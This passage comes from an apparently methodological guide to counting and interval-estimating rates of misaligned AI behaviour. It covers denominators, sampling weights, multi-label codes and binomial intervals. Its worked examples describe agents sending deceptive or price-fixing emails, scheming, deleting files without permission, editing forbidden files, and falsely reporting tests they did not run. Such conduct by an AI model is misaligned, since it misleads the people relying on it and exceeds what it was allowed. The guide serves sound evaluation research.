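| Email | 325 of 2,583 | 12.6% | What share of the agents' emails is misaligned? |
| Agent-run | 59 of 79 | 74.7% | How often does an agent send at least one misaligned email in up to a year of trading? |
| Simulation | 20 of 20 | 100% | How often does a market contain at least one such email in a year? |

Estimating how many emails a human reviewer would have to deal with requires the rate per email. A company about to let one agent trade for a year may care more about the rate per agent-run, especially if a single attempt at price-fixing could lead to a court case.

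The rates rise with the size of the unit because a larger unit counts as positive if any email in it does. If each email had the same independent probability *p* of being misaligned, the probability of at least one among *m* emails would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* at 12.6%, that probability is about 49% for five emails, 74% for ten, and 99% for 33, which is roughly the average number per agent-run. The observed rate of 74.7% is well below 99% because misaligned emails clustered in some agent-runs, and agents that wrote little had few chances to send one. Simulations contained 129 emails on average, so it is unsurprising that all 20 had at least one misaligned email.

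The share of units with at least one instance depends on how long each unit lasts. If the simulation ran for five years, the rate per agent-run would probably rise even if the agents behaved no worse. Reports should always state the duration alongside such a rate, and comparing the rate between a one-week study and a one-year study would be misleading.

Rates for large units also respond less to changes in the definition. When Li and colleagues removed every email in the false-claim category, the rate per email fell from 12.6% to 4.4%, but 17 of the 20 simulations still contained misaligned email. One remaining case is enough to keep a simulation in the count. The figure is therefore stable but uninformative, since a simulation with one misaligned email counts the same as a simulation with 50.

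The rate per email has a different weakness: it gives the most weight to the models that wrote the most emails. The number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469, and the share that was misaligned ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, so one model with many emails could have largely determined the overall rate. The weighting made little difference here, because the average across the 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is similar, at about 13.1%, when each model counts equally.

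The researchers repeated the whole classification with two replacement judges from other companies, which gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4% of emails. Changing the judge moved the rate by at most about two percentage points, while changing the unit moved it by up to 87. None of these rates describes email between AI agents in general, because the sampling frame was one simulated market.

### Which units could have received the code

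Li and colleagues put 211 of 2,583 emails, or 8.2%, in the false-claim category. But an email that says only "thanks for the order" cannot contain a false factual claim, and only 877 emails made a factual claim of the kind the researchers could check. With 877 as the denominator, the rate is about 24%. This figure is approximate because the two counts come from different stages of the classification, but it is still about three times the rate for all emails.

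The 8.2% is the share of all emails that contain a falsehood. The 24% is closer to what an agent's trading partner needs to know when an email makes a claim. The lower rate also depends on how many emails the agents send without factual claims. If they had sent twice as many of these, it would have fallen to 4.9% with no change in their honesty, while the 24% would have stayed the same.

Eligibility matters just as much for good behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether agents checked their facts before sending an email. Of 2,583 emails, 755 contained at least one claim that the agent could have settled with its own tools. In 20.5% of those 755 (about 155 emails), the agent had checked such a claim immediately before sending. Dividing by all 2,583 would give only 6% and would count emails with nothing the agent could check, such as thank-you notes, as failures to check.

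Missing records can also make a unit ineligible. To see whether agents intended to mislead, the researchers looked at the reasoning that preceded each misaligned email. Reasoning was available for 218 of the 325 emails, and it explicitly confirmed the intent in 33 of those 218 (15.1%). Dividing by 325 would have given 10.2%, but that would treat the 107 emails without reasoning as if the researchers had read it and found no explicit confirmation. Dividing by 218 is better, though the result applies to all 325 emails only if the missing reasoning resembles the rest.

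In the invented study, suppose the logs show that the agent ran no tests in 60 of the 1,152 runs that produced a report, and that all 18 flagged runs are among these 60. Then the agent gave a false report in 30% of the runs where it skipped the tests. The 1.5% is the better measure of how often users receive a false report. But a developer could reduce it to zero by making the agent always run the tests, without making it any more honest about steps it skips, so the 30% is the better measure of honesty.

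A narrow denominator usually produces a more striking number, so researchers should define eligibility before they see the results. Eligibility is itself a coding decision, and coders can get it wrong. When Li's team compared its three judges on the emails they flagged, 339 of the 472 recorded disagreements arose because one judge had not picked out a claim that could be checked. Judges who found the same claim seldom disagreed about whether it was false, because the same program checked it for all three.

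### When a quality score sets the denominator

Some studies use a quality score to decide which units to count. This is common in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The same training can make answers incoherent, and researchers don't want to count incoherent answers as harmful.

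*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this effect and applied it to eight models and 13 training datasets. Two LLM judges score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence, and again for behaviour. The benchmark excludes answers with a coherence score of 50 or below from the denominator, and counts the remaining answers as misaligned if their behaviour score is below 30. It keeps refusals in the denominator for behaviours such as giving dangerous instructions, because refusing is the right response, but excludes them for behaviours such as hallucination, because a refusal gives the judge nothing to compare with the correct answer.

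This denominator is gated, which is a problem because training can change which answers pass the gate. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for the model Qwen3-8B and by 23 for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining answers may be a skewed subset.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers before training, of which 950 are coherent. Of the coherent answers, 95 are misaligned, a gated rate of 10%. After training, only 700 of 1,000 answers are coherent and 105 of those are misaligned, a gated rate of 15%. The rate rises by half, mostly because the denominator is smaller, while the number of coherent, misaligned answers rises only from 95 to 105.

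Domingues and colleagues moved the coherence threshold to 30 and to 70, combining each setting with several misalignment thresholds, and the ranking of the eight models barely changed. They also recalculated their results using only the items they could score both before and after training, and the new results correlated perfectly with the originals. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the two sets of items did not drive the comparison. However, this recalculation cannot show how the model would have answered the excluded items if it had stayed coherent, because those items are missing from both versions.

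Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, made the opposite choice and kept incoherent answers in the denominator, counting them as not misaligned. They gave a model a set of harmful answers, either as examples of how an assistant responds or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. Presenting the harmful answers as examples rather than as documents raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for advice on extreme sports. Without any coherence filter the differences were 34.4 and 33.4 points, so the main finding does not depend on the filter.

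If every answer stays in the denominator, the rate is the share of all answers that are both coherent and misaligned. However, this rate can fall just because a model becomes incoherent. The best solution is to report the share of answers that passed the gate beside the gated rate. In the invented case, 70% of answers passed and 15% of those were misaligned, so 10.5% of all answers were both coherent and misaligned.

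### Samples chosen because they looked suspicious

Reading transcripts at random is inefficient for finding rare behaviour. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling categories that are rare but important, and give the example of mental health crises that make up only 5% of a set of conversations. The resulting sample overrepresents crises, but a researcher can still estimate their overall rate if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

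Suppose a company has logged 10,000 runs of the coding agent in ordinary use, and a keyword search marks 200 of them as suspicious. An engineer reads a random sample of 100 suspicious runs and another of 100 from the remaining 9,800. The engineer finds false test reports in 60 runs from the first sample and two from the second. That is 62 of the 200 runs read, or 31%, but this rate describes only those 200 runs.

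To estimate the rate in the whole log, the engineer must weight each sampled run by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each suspicious run had a 1 in 2 chance, so each one the engineer read counts as two runs. Each of the other runs had a 1 in 98 chance, so each one the engineer read counts as 98.

| Group | Runs in the log | Runs read | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
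| Suspicious | 200 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Not suspicious | 9,800 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 62 | | 316 |

The estimated rate is 316 of 10,000, or about 3.2%. A run with selection probability π counts as 1/π runs if it is sampled, so on average it contributes π × 1/π = 1, just as it would if the engineer had read every run. Adding up the weighted cases therefore gives the right total on average over repeated samples.

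Any one sample can still be far off. Here, 196 of the estimated 316 cases come from two transcripts. If the engineer had found one case instead of two among the runs that were not suspicious, the estimate would have been 2.2%, and with three it would have been 4.1%. The effective sample size, a common rule of thumb for this loss of precision, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 104, so the 200 transcripts estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 104 picked entirely at random would. However, the engineer gets 62 real cases to study, while a random sample of 200 would be expected to contain about six.

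Domingues and colleagues faced a severe version of this problem when they chose their LLM judges. They compared candidates with a human's labels on a sample that deliberately included many refusals and borderline answers. The sampling rates were about 1 in 62 for explicit refusals and 1 in 922 for answers that earlier judges had agreed were aligned. Reweighting reduced the effective sample size from roughly 185 labelled answers to about 35. It also lowered the agreement between the human and one of the chosen judges from 0.74 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weighted figure still excluded about 63,000 of the 252,000 eligible answers, because the researchers never sampled the group they belonged to.

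Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of selection. If the engineer had read only suspicious runs, the estimate of 120 cases would suggest a rate of at least about 1.2% in the whole log, but the engineer would know nothing about the other 9,800 runs. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing some of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag.

Weighting is also impossible when nobody knows each run's chance of being selected. An engineer who browses the log and saves whatever looks odd may collect excellent examples, but nobody can tell how many runs each one represents. A researcher who inherits such a collection should report what it contains and not calculate a rate for the log.

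### Rates from a company's own data

Companies that run chatbots can choose between several denominators. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of weekly active users and 0.01% of messages show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania.

These rates correspond to 700 in every million weekly users and 100 in every million messages. The user rate is more relevant to planning support for people in distress, and the message rate to estimating how much text a monitoring system would flag. The user rate is about seven times higher because one such message is presumably enough for a user to count, while most of that user's other messages may be about something else.

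Combining the two rates also gives an estimate of how many flagged messages each flagged user sends. If the average user sends *m* messages a week, there are 0.0001 × *m* flagged messages and 0.0007 flagged users for every user, so each flagged user sends *m*/7 flagged messages on average. With an average of 21 messages a week, for example, that would be about three. This estimate is rough because both rates are rounded, and it assumes that they use the same definition and period.

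The user rate covers a single week, so readers can't work out a yearly rate from it alone. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly rate would still be about 0.07%. If different people showed them every week, it would be about 3.6% of a stable group of users. The weekly rate also doesn't measure how many users actually have psychosis or mania, since a message is not a diagnosis and some people never mention their symptoms. Nor does it show whether using ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

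heise also reports that the share of these conversations in which the model responded as OpenAI wanted rose from 27% to 92%. Unwanted responses would then have fallen from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI itself gives a reduction of 65% to 80%. The likeliest explanation is that the figures come from different sets of conversations, which is easy to miss when a news report gives the percentages without their denominators.

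### Incident counts with no denominator

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so they often rely on what users make public. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched 183,420 transcripts posted on the social network X for signs that AI systems were covertly pursuing their own goals. They wanted evidence from real use because behaviour in artificial tests may not occur elsewhere. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the study documented nearly 700 cases, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission.

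Dividing 700 by 183,420 gives a rate of about 0.4% among posted transcripts. This figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because people are much more likely to post a conversation in which an agent deleted their files than one in which it sorted them correctly. Uneventful runs are missing here, as they are from the submissions to the Misalignment Bounty.

The number of cases such a search finds is roughly the number of uses, times the rate of the behaviour, times the share of cases users notice, times the share of those they post, times the share of posts the researchers find. If use of AI agents doubles and users become twice as likely to post what they notice, the count will quadruple even if the agents behave as before. A rising count therefore doesn't establish that the behaviour is becoming more common per use, though it may mean that more people are encountering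 it.

The unit being counted can also be unclear. The OECD monitor records the whole study of nearly 700 cases as one entry, so a count of entries gives it the same weight as a single accident. In a collection of posts, several people may describe the same event, or one post may describe an agent that misbehaved on five occasions. A usable count requires a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same incident.

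Verified cases show that the behaviour occurs outside tests, and the number of distinct cases is the minimum number of times it happened. Public posts cannot provide a rate, but a company with complete logs could estimate one by using the same cases to write a codebook and applying it to a random sample of all its conversations.

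## Counting codes that exclude each other and codes that can co-occur

Most codebooks contain several codes, and the researcher has to decide whether each transcript gets only one (exclusive codes) or can get more than one (multi-label codes). This choice determines what the percentages add up to, and therefore how to read each one.

### What the percentages add up to

Exclusive codes sort transcripts into separate groups, so readers can check the rates, which must add up to 100%, apart from rounding. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase for systems in which several language models work together, sorts one system's incorrect outputs into wrong answers, format errors and others. On two of three tests, the shares add up to 100%. On the third, they are 79.66%, 22.34% and 0%, which add up to 102%, so at least one figure is wrong.

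When codes exclude each other, the codebook needs an "other" code for transcripts that fit no definition and an "unclear" code for those in which the coder can't tell what happened. It's best to keep the two separate, because a large "other" group suggests that the codebook lacks a code, while a large "unclear" group suggests incomplete transcripts or vague definitions. The codebook also needs a priority rule for choosing between codes when two apply.

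Multi-label codes need no priority rule, because each code is a separate yes-or-no question. Their rates can add up to more or less than 100%. The sum is the average number of labels per transcript, so if the rates add up to 230%, transcripts have 2.3 labels on average.

Suppose a team codes 200 transcripts of a coding agent for three problems. Code A is "ignores an instruction", B is "reports tests it did not run" and C is "calls unfinished work finished". The judge finds no problem in 90 transcripts. It assigns 140 labels across the other 110, and 60 of those labels are A.

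| Base | Calculation | Rate of code A |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| All labels | 60 of 140 | 43% |
| Transcripts with any code | 60 of 110 | 55% |

If the team writes only "ignored instructions: 43%", most readers will assume that the agent ignored instructions in 43% of transcripts. That would be 86 transcripts instead of 60.

A code's share of labels can also change when the behaviour it describes doesn't. Suppose a new version of the agent still ignores instructions (code A) in 60 of 200 transcripts, but the labels for B and C fall from 80 to 20. Code A's share of labels rises from 43% to 75%, and a reader may conclude that the agent now follows instructions less often. The share of transcripts with any code can also mislead, because adding a code to the codebook can raise the number of such transcripts above 110. The share of all transcripts is the best default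 because neither change affects it.

### Whether a failure taxonomy counts runs or failures

The most widely used list of ways groups of AI agents fail shows how easily the denominator of a percentage can become unclear. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines 14 failure modes in three categories and records a yes or no for each mode in each transcript, so the design is multi-label. A caption describes the resulting percentages as prevalence over 1,642 transcripts, which sounds like the share of transcripts with each failure.

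However, the 14 percentages are almost certainly shares of all the failures found, not shares of transcripts. They add up to about 100%, which shares of transcripts would do only if the average transcript contained almost exactly one failure mode. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes earlier figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, from a smaller set of transcripts. These also add up to about 100%, and it is very unlikely that both datasets average one failure per transcript.

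Multiplying a share of labels by the average number of labels per transcript gives a rate per transcript. In the invented example, 43% × 0.7 gives 30%. A failure mode that makes up 11.8% of all failures would occur in 23.6% of transcripts if the average transcript had two failures, and in 35.4% if it had three. Anyone who reads the published percentages as rates per transcript could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three.

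*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) spreads this confusion by repeating the percentages from Cemri and colleagues but describing them as "prevalence rates across our trajectories". It then reports that one model, Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. If these rates were shares of a list that adds up to 100%, the other figures given would leave at most 41% for step repetition, so the two sets of percentages must have different denominators. The per-run rates are also more informative, because they show that repeating steps was not a sign of failure for this model.

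### What a priority rule hides

Dubois and colleagues used exclusive codes to classify refusals in hacking challenges. Their four classes were no refusal (the agent earnestly tries), partial refusal (it refuses to some extent but makes meaningful progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without explicitly refusing) and critical refusal (it keeps refusing and never attempts the task). They considered letting the judge stop reading at the first refusal, a priority rule under which that refusal would have determined the code, but decided against it because an agent may refuse and later comply.

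Some transcripts could still fall between these classes. For example, an agent might explicitly refuse, then make a brief attempt that achieves nothing. This refusal isn't partial because the agent made no meaningful progress, isn't indirect because it refused openly, and isn't critical because it attempted the task. The prompt tells the judge to pick "the most appropriate category", so the judge must decide which class takes priority. There is no "other" class, although Dubois and colleagues recommend considering one because it can reveal behaviour the researchers had not anticipated. The gap seems to have mattered little in practice, since the judge's labels were 99.0% accurate on a validation set of 400 transcripts.

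A priority rule undercounts the lower-priority behaviour more when the two behaviours often occur together. In the invented study of 1,200 transcripts, the judge flagged 18 for false test reports. Suppose it also flagged 25 for edits to a forbidden file, including 12 of those 18. If the team makes the codes exclusive and gives priority to the forbidden edit as the more serious, its table will show 25 forbidden edits and only six false reports, and the rate of false reports will fall from 1.5% to 0.5%.

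The hidden cases can reappear later. If a developer locks the forbidden files and the agent otherwise behaves as before, the table will show no forbidden edits and 18 false reports. The lock will make false reports seem to have tripled, although the agent is as honest as before.

To avoid this problem, coders can record every code that applies and then use a written priority rule to produce the exclusive version. If the team publishes both, readers can apply a different rule. A team that records only the highest-priority code can't recover the others without coding the transcripts again. Exclusive codes suit outcomes that can't coincide, such as whether a run ended by itself or hit the time limit.

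### How merging and splitting change the ranking

How finely the codebook divides problems also affects which one is most common. Among the 200 invented transcripts, 60 have code A (ignores an instruction), 45 have B (reports tests it did not run) and 35 have C (calls unfinished work finished), so A is the most common. But B and C are both ways of misreporting work. Ten transcripts contain both, so a merged code "misreports its work" would apply to 45 + 35 − 10 = 70 transcripts, more than A.

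Splitting a code can have the same effect. If 32 of the transcripts with code A involve an instruction about format and the other 28 involve one about content, neither new code reaches 45. B then comes first, although the agent's behaviour is the same in all three versions.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) codes 3,211 failed runs at three levels, with six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. A researcher with such a codebook can report whichever level suits the question, but should choose it before seeing the counts. The most specific level also needs far more data. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad and narrower categories, but on average only about 21 of the 26 specific labels (80.8%). Even samples of 2,000 runs sometimes missed a label. A ranking of specific labels from a small study would therefore leave some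 out.

### A co-occurrence table

Researchers who use multi-label codes should publish a table of how often each pair of codes occurs together. For the 200 invented transcripts, it might look like this:

| | A: ignores an instruction | B: reports tests it did not run | C: calls unfinished work finished | This code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | 17 | 8 | 40 |
| B | 17 | **45** | 10 | 23 |
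| C | 8 | 10 | **35** | 22 |

The bold figures are the totals for each code. Seventeen transcripts have both A and B, which is 28% of the 60 with A and 38% of the 45 with B. Readers can use the table to work out how merging two codes would change the counts, or how many cases a priority rule would hide. The last column is necessary because the number of transcripts with all three codes, here five, can't be worked out from the pair counts.

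A large overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two codes are related. If A and B were unrelated, about 60 × 45 ÷ 200 = 13.5 transcripts would contain both, so 17 is only slightly more than expected. Koziol and Bilder (2014), in *MRCV*, give a clearer example from a survey that asked 279 Kansas pig farmers which contaminants they tested for and how they stored waste. The largest overlap was 27 farmers who tested for nitrogen and used a lagoon, but about half of all the farmers used lagoons. The strongest association was between testing for nitrogen and using natural drainage. Only two of the 40 farmers who tested for nitrogen used natural drainage, compared with 83 of the 239 who didn't. Koziol and Bilder therefore recommend also showing how many people chose only one item of each pair and how many chose neither.

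### When a language model assigns several labels

A co-occurrence table is only as reliable as the judge's second and third labels. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 models label texts that may need several labels, such as tweets expressing more than one emotion. They examined the probability of each label at every step of the model's answer. The models usually put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote it, and then did the same for another. In effect, the models chose labels one at a time rather than evaluating them all together.

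Even when a model went on to add another label to a tweet, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next one chosen in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. If that label wasn't chosen next, the model usually never assigned it. The second label assigned was also less accurate than the first. A judge that works this way may undercount secondary codes, much as an unwritten priority rule would.

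Ma and colleagues gave the models ten worked examples in the prompt and varied how many had several labels. The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share among the examples. A team that illustrates its codebook only with single-problem transcripts may therefore find few transcripts with two problems.

An alternative is to ask about each code in a separate prompt, but this does not always improve accuracy. When Ma and colleagues tried it with the larger model, the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on one emotion dataset but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on a dataset of moral judgements. Separate prompts also cost more, because checking 1,200 transcripts for 14 codes takes 16,800 prompts instead of 1,200.

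These results come from one family of now outdated models, and mostly from subjective tasks such as recognising emotions. In 2026, Dubois and colleagues still listed whether to judge one behaviour or several at a time as an open question. A team can settle it for its own judge by coding a few hundred transcripts both ways and checking the differences by hand. If separate prompts yield many more secondary codes, and the transcripts support them, the combined prompt is undercounting.

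### Intervals for several codes

Codes that can co-occur are the simpler case, because each code's confidence interval can be calculated as if it were the only code. Code A appears in 60 of 200 transcripts, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The same method would not work for 60 of 140 labels, because labels from the same transcript are not independent.

To test whether A is more common than B, the team can use McNemar's test, which compares two codes applied to the same transcripts. It ignores the 17 transcripts with both codes and the 112 with neither, leaving 43 with A but not B and 28 with B but not A. If the codes were equally common in general, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. A is the most common code in this sample, but the evidence that it is the most common in general is weak.

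Researchers who use exclusive codes usually want to describe the whole set of codes, for example by breaking failures down into ten types. Ten separate 95% intervals would each have a 5% chance of missing the true share, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 50%. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all ten contain the true shares in 95% of samples.

Goodman (1965), in *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, gave a simple way to calculate them. For *k* categories and a total error of α, each interval gets an error of α/*k*. If a category has an observed share *p* among *N* units, its interval contains every value π for which

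(*p* − π)² ≤ *B* × π(1 − π) / *N*

where *B* is the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds with probability α/*k*. For four refusal classes and a total error of 5%, *B* is about 6.2, against 3.8 for a single interval, which makes each interval roughly a quarter wider.

Goodman's example used 870 machines that had failed in ten different ways, and its intervals had a total error of 10%. The most common failure accounted for 297 machines (34.1%), with an interval of 30.1% to 38.4%. The rarest accounted for five (0.6%), with an interval of 0.2% to 1.7%. An earlier method gave intervals about one and a half times as long in large samples.

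Goodman also gave intervals for the differences between categories, which are needed to rank them. Ten categories have 45 pairs, so the interval for each difference is allowed an error rate of 10%/45. The most common failure exceeds the second (173 machines) by between about 7 and 22 percentage points, so the data support ranking it first. But the data are not enough to order the two failures with 67 and 58 machines, because their difference of one percentage point has a margin of error of about four points.

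Sison and Glaz (1995), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals and Sample Size Determination for Multinomial Proportions*, calculated intervals that account for each unit belonging to only one category. For 467 crimes divided among the seven days of a week, their intervals differed little from Goodman's. For the day with 56 crimes, Goodman's interval was 8.5% to 16.6% and theirs was 7.9% to 16.4%. The reduction in width was larger for 250 units spread evenly over 50 categories, where Goodman's intervals ran from 0.5% to 7.5% and theirs from 0% to 5.3%.

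They also reported that in this second case Goodman's intervals were all correct in only 11.3% of simulated samples, against 97.0% for their own. The 11.3% is hard to reconcile with Goodman's formula, which gives a category with just one unit an interval of 0% to 4.9%, and this includes the true share of 2%. A direct calculation gives Goodman's formula a success rate of around 90%. A cruder formula, *p* plus or minus a margin, would produce a figure close to the reported one, because it fails whenever a category has no units or only one.

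Sison and Glaz's intervals have nearly the same width for common and rare categories, except where the lower limit is cut off at zero. They suit data with many categories of similar size, and *Constructing two-sided simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions for small counts* also finds that they perform well there. When there are a few categories of very unequal size, such as refusal classes, Goodman's intervals are more informative about the rare ones. The Python library statsmodels calculates both. Both methods assume independent units, so repeated runs of one task need further adjustment.

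### Comparing groups on multi-label codes

Researchers often want to know whether codes differ between two models or two groups of people. They usually compare tables of counts with the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the groups were alike. The test works for exclusive codes but not for multi-label codes, because one transcript can add to several cells and the test treats every label as independent.

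Agresti and Liu (1999), in *Modeling a Categorical Variable Allowing Arbitrarily Many Category Choices*, examined a survey in which 262 Kansas livestock farmers ticked all their main sources of veterinary information, giving 453 answers. The question was whether the sources differed between five levels of education. Running the ordinary test on the 453 answers would overstate the number of independent observations and ignore, for each source, the farmers who did not tick it.

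Loughin and Scherer had already proposed a corrected test, but Agresti and Liu found that its result depended on whether a researcher counted the sources that farmers used or the sources they did not use. The two counts contain the same information, but the first gave a *p*-value of 0.049 and the second gave 0.105, which fall on either side of the customary threshold of 0.05.

The simplest valid alternative is to test each code separately, with a yes and a no column, and then correct for the number of codes. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of codes. Among the five sources, the smallest *p*-value was about 0.027, which becomes 0.136 after correction, so the test results show no convincing difference.

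A single overall test can be more sensitive. One option is to add the five separate chi-squared statistics and compare the total with totals from many artificial samples in which education makes no difference. This bootstrap gave a *p*-value of 0.062. Agresti and Liu preferred to model the probability of each answer directly while allowing a person's answers to be related. Depending on how they fitted and tested this model, the *p*-value was 0.03, 0.06 or 0.14. They concluded that the evidence for a difference was weak, which describes the data more fairly than any one of those numbers.

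Bilder and Loughin extended these methods to pairs of multi-label questions, and Koziol and Bilder wrote a package that implements them in the statistical language R. The package can also compare one set of multi-label codes between groups, which a team needs to do when comparing two agents.

### Comparing dozens of codes

The more codes a researcher compares, the more differences will appear by chance. If two models behave identically and a team tests 26 independent codes at the 5% level, it should expect 1.3 false positives and has a 74% chance of at least one. If the paper reports only the one code that differed, readers can't tell that the team tested 26.

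With the Bonferroni correction, a difference in one of 26 codes would need a *p*-value below 0.0019 to be significant. Among the pig farmers, the overlap between nitrogen testing and lagoons had a *p*-value of about 0.026 before correction and 0.32 after correction for 12 pairs. The link with natural drainage remained significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0019.

The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, and it becomes overly conservative when there are many tests, according to the documentation of the R package on RDocumentation. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest of 26 *p*-values with 0.05/26, the next with 0.05/25 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. For an exploratory study that will check its findings on new transcripts, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often a better choice, because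 it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences and detects more real ones.

A team can make the correction for multiple tests much smaller by naming two or three codes of main interest before looking at the results and treating the rest as exploratory. The correction must cover every code the team tested, including those it left out of the paper. It should also cover alternative versions of a code, because a team that tries several ways of merging codes and keeps the one with the clearest difference has run several tests.

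## Putting a confidence interval on a rate, including rare and unobserved behaviours

If the team ran its coding agent another 1,200 times, the judge would probably not flag exactly 18 transcripts again. A confidence interval accounts for this chance variation, but the usual formula gives poor intervals for rare behaviours, and even the better formulas give intervals that are far too narrow when runs resemble each other. For now, this section assumes that the judge coded every transcript correctly, since coding mistakes need a separate correction.

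### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval. If *x* of *n* units have the code, the observed rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*, and the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies from one sample to the next. For 18 of 1,200, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points, so the interval is 0.81% to 2.19%.

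The formula assumes that the observed rate varies symmetrically around the true one. That is roughly right for common behaviours but wrong for rare ones, because a count can be well above its average but can't fall below zero. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that has too few cases by chance gets an interval that is too low and too narrow. If the team finds one case in 1,200 runs, the interval runs from −0.08% to 0.25%. If it finds none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 1,200 runs without a case can't prove the behaviour impossible.

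If the true rate is 0.1%, about 30% of studies with 1,200 runs will find no cases, and their Wald intervals will all miss the true rate. The method's coverage, the share of studies in which the interval contains the true rate, is therefore about 70% instead of 95%. McGrath and Burke (2023) calculate in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that coverage is 45% with 600 runs.

Adding more units doesn't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. For a true rate of 10%, McGrath and Burke's figures show coverage falling from 87.6% with 20 units to 80.9% with 30, then rising to 91.4% with 40 and falling to 87.9% with 50. Coverage jumps like this because counts are whole numbers. The example with 50 units meets the common rule that the Wald interval is safe with at least five expected cases, yet its coverage is only 87.9%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for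 a Binomial Proportion*, called such textbook rules "misleading and defective".

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval corrects the standard error. For every possible true rate *p*, it uses the standard error that would apply if *p* were true. It then keeps each *p* that is close enough to the observed rate:

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

This is the inequality that Goodman used for several categories, with *z* = 1.96 for a single 95% interval. Solving it for *p* gives the limits:

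[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 of 1,200, the 95% Wilson interval is (1.66% ± 0.71%) / 1.0032, or 0.95% to 2.36%. The upper limit is further from the observed rate of 1.5% than the lower limit is, as it should be for a rare behaviour.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a study would have a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or fewer cases, and its lower limit is the rate that gives the same chance of finding 18 or more. If the units are independent, the interval is guaranteed at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

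The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior (a probability distribution for the true rate before seeing the data) and updates it with the counts. The prior is Beta(½, ½), so the updated distribution is Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½), as if the team had seen an extra half a case and half a non-case. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, but the other intervals can't be read this way.

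| Cases in 1,200 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.32% | 0% to 0.31% | 0% to 0.21% |
| 1 | −0.08% to 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.47% | 0.002% to 0.46% | 0.01% to 0.39% |
| 18 | 0.81% to 2.19% | 0.95% to 2.36% | 0.89% to 2.36% | 0.92% to 2.31% |

(For a count of zero, the Jeffreys lower limit is set to 0% by convention.)

With 18 cases, the three better intervals barely differ. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* recommends Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples and Agresti–Coull for larger ones. The Agresti–Coull interval adds about two cases and two non-cases, then applies the Wald formula. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also chose Wilson for a single yes-or-no rate. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than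 15 items.

Wilson is therefore a good default. Clopper–Pearson has guaranteed coverage, so it is better when people will rely on the upper limit, as in a claim that a behaviour is rare enough to be safe. Jeffreys suits anyone who wants a probability statement about the rate, but its upper limit for zero cases is the least conservative of the three.

### When the behaviour never appears

Readers can learn almost nothing from "we never observed it" without the number of runs. An upper limit on the rate makes the claim usable and is easy to derive.

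If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

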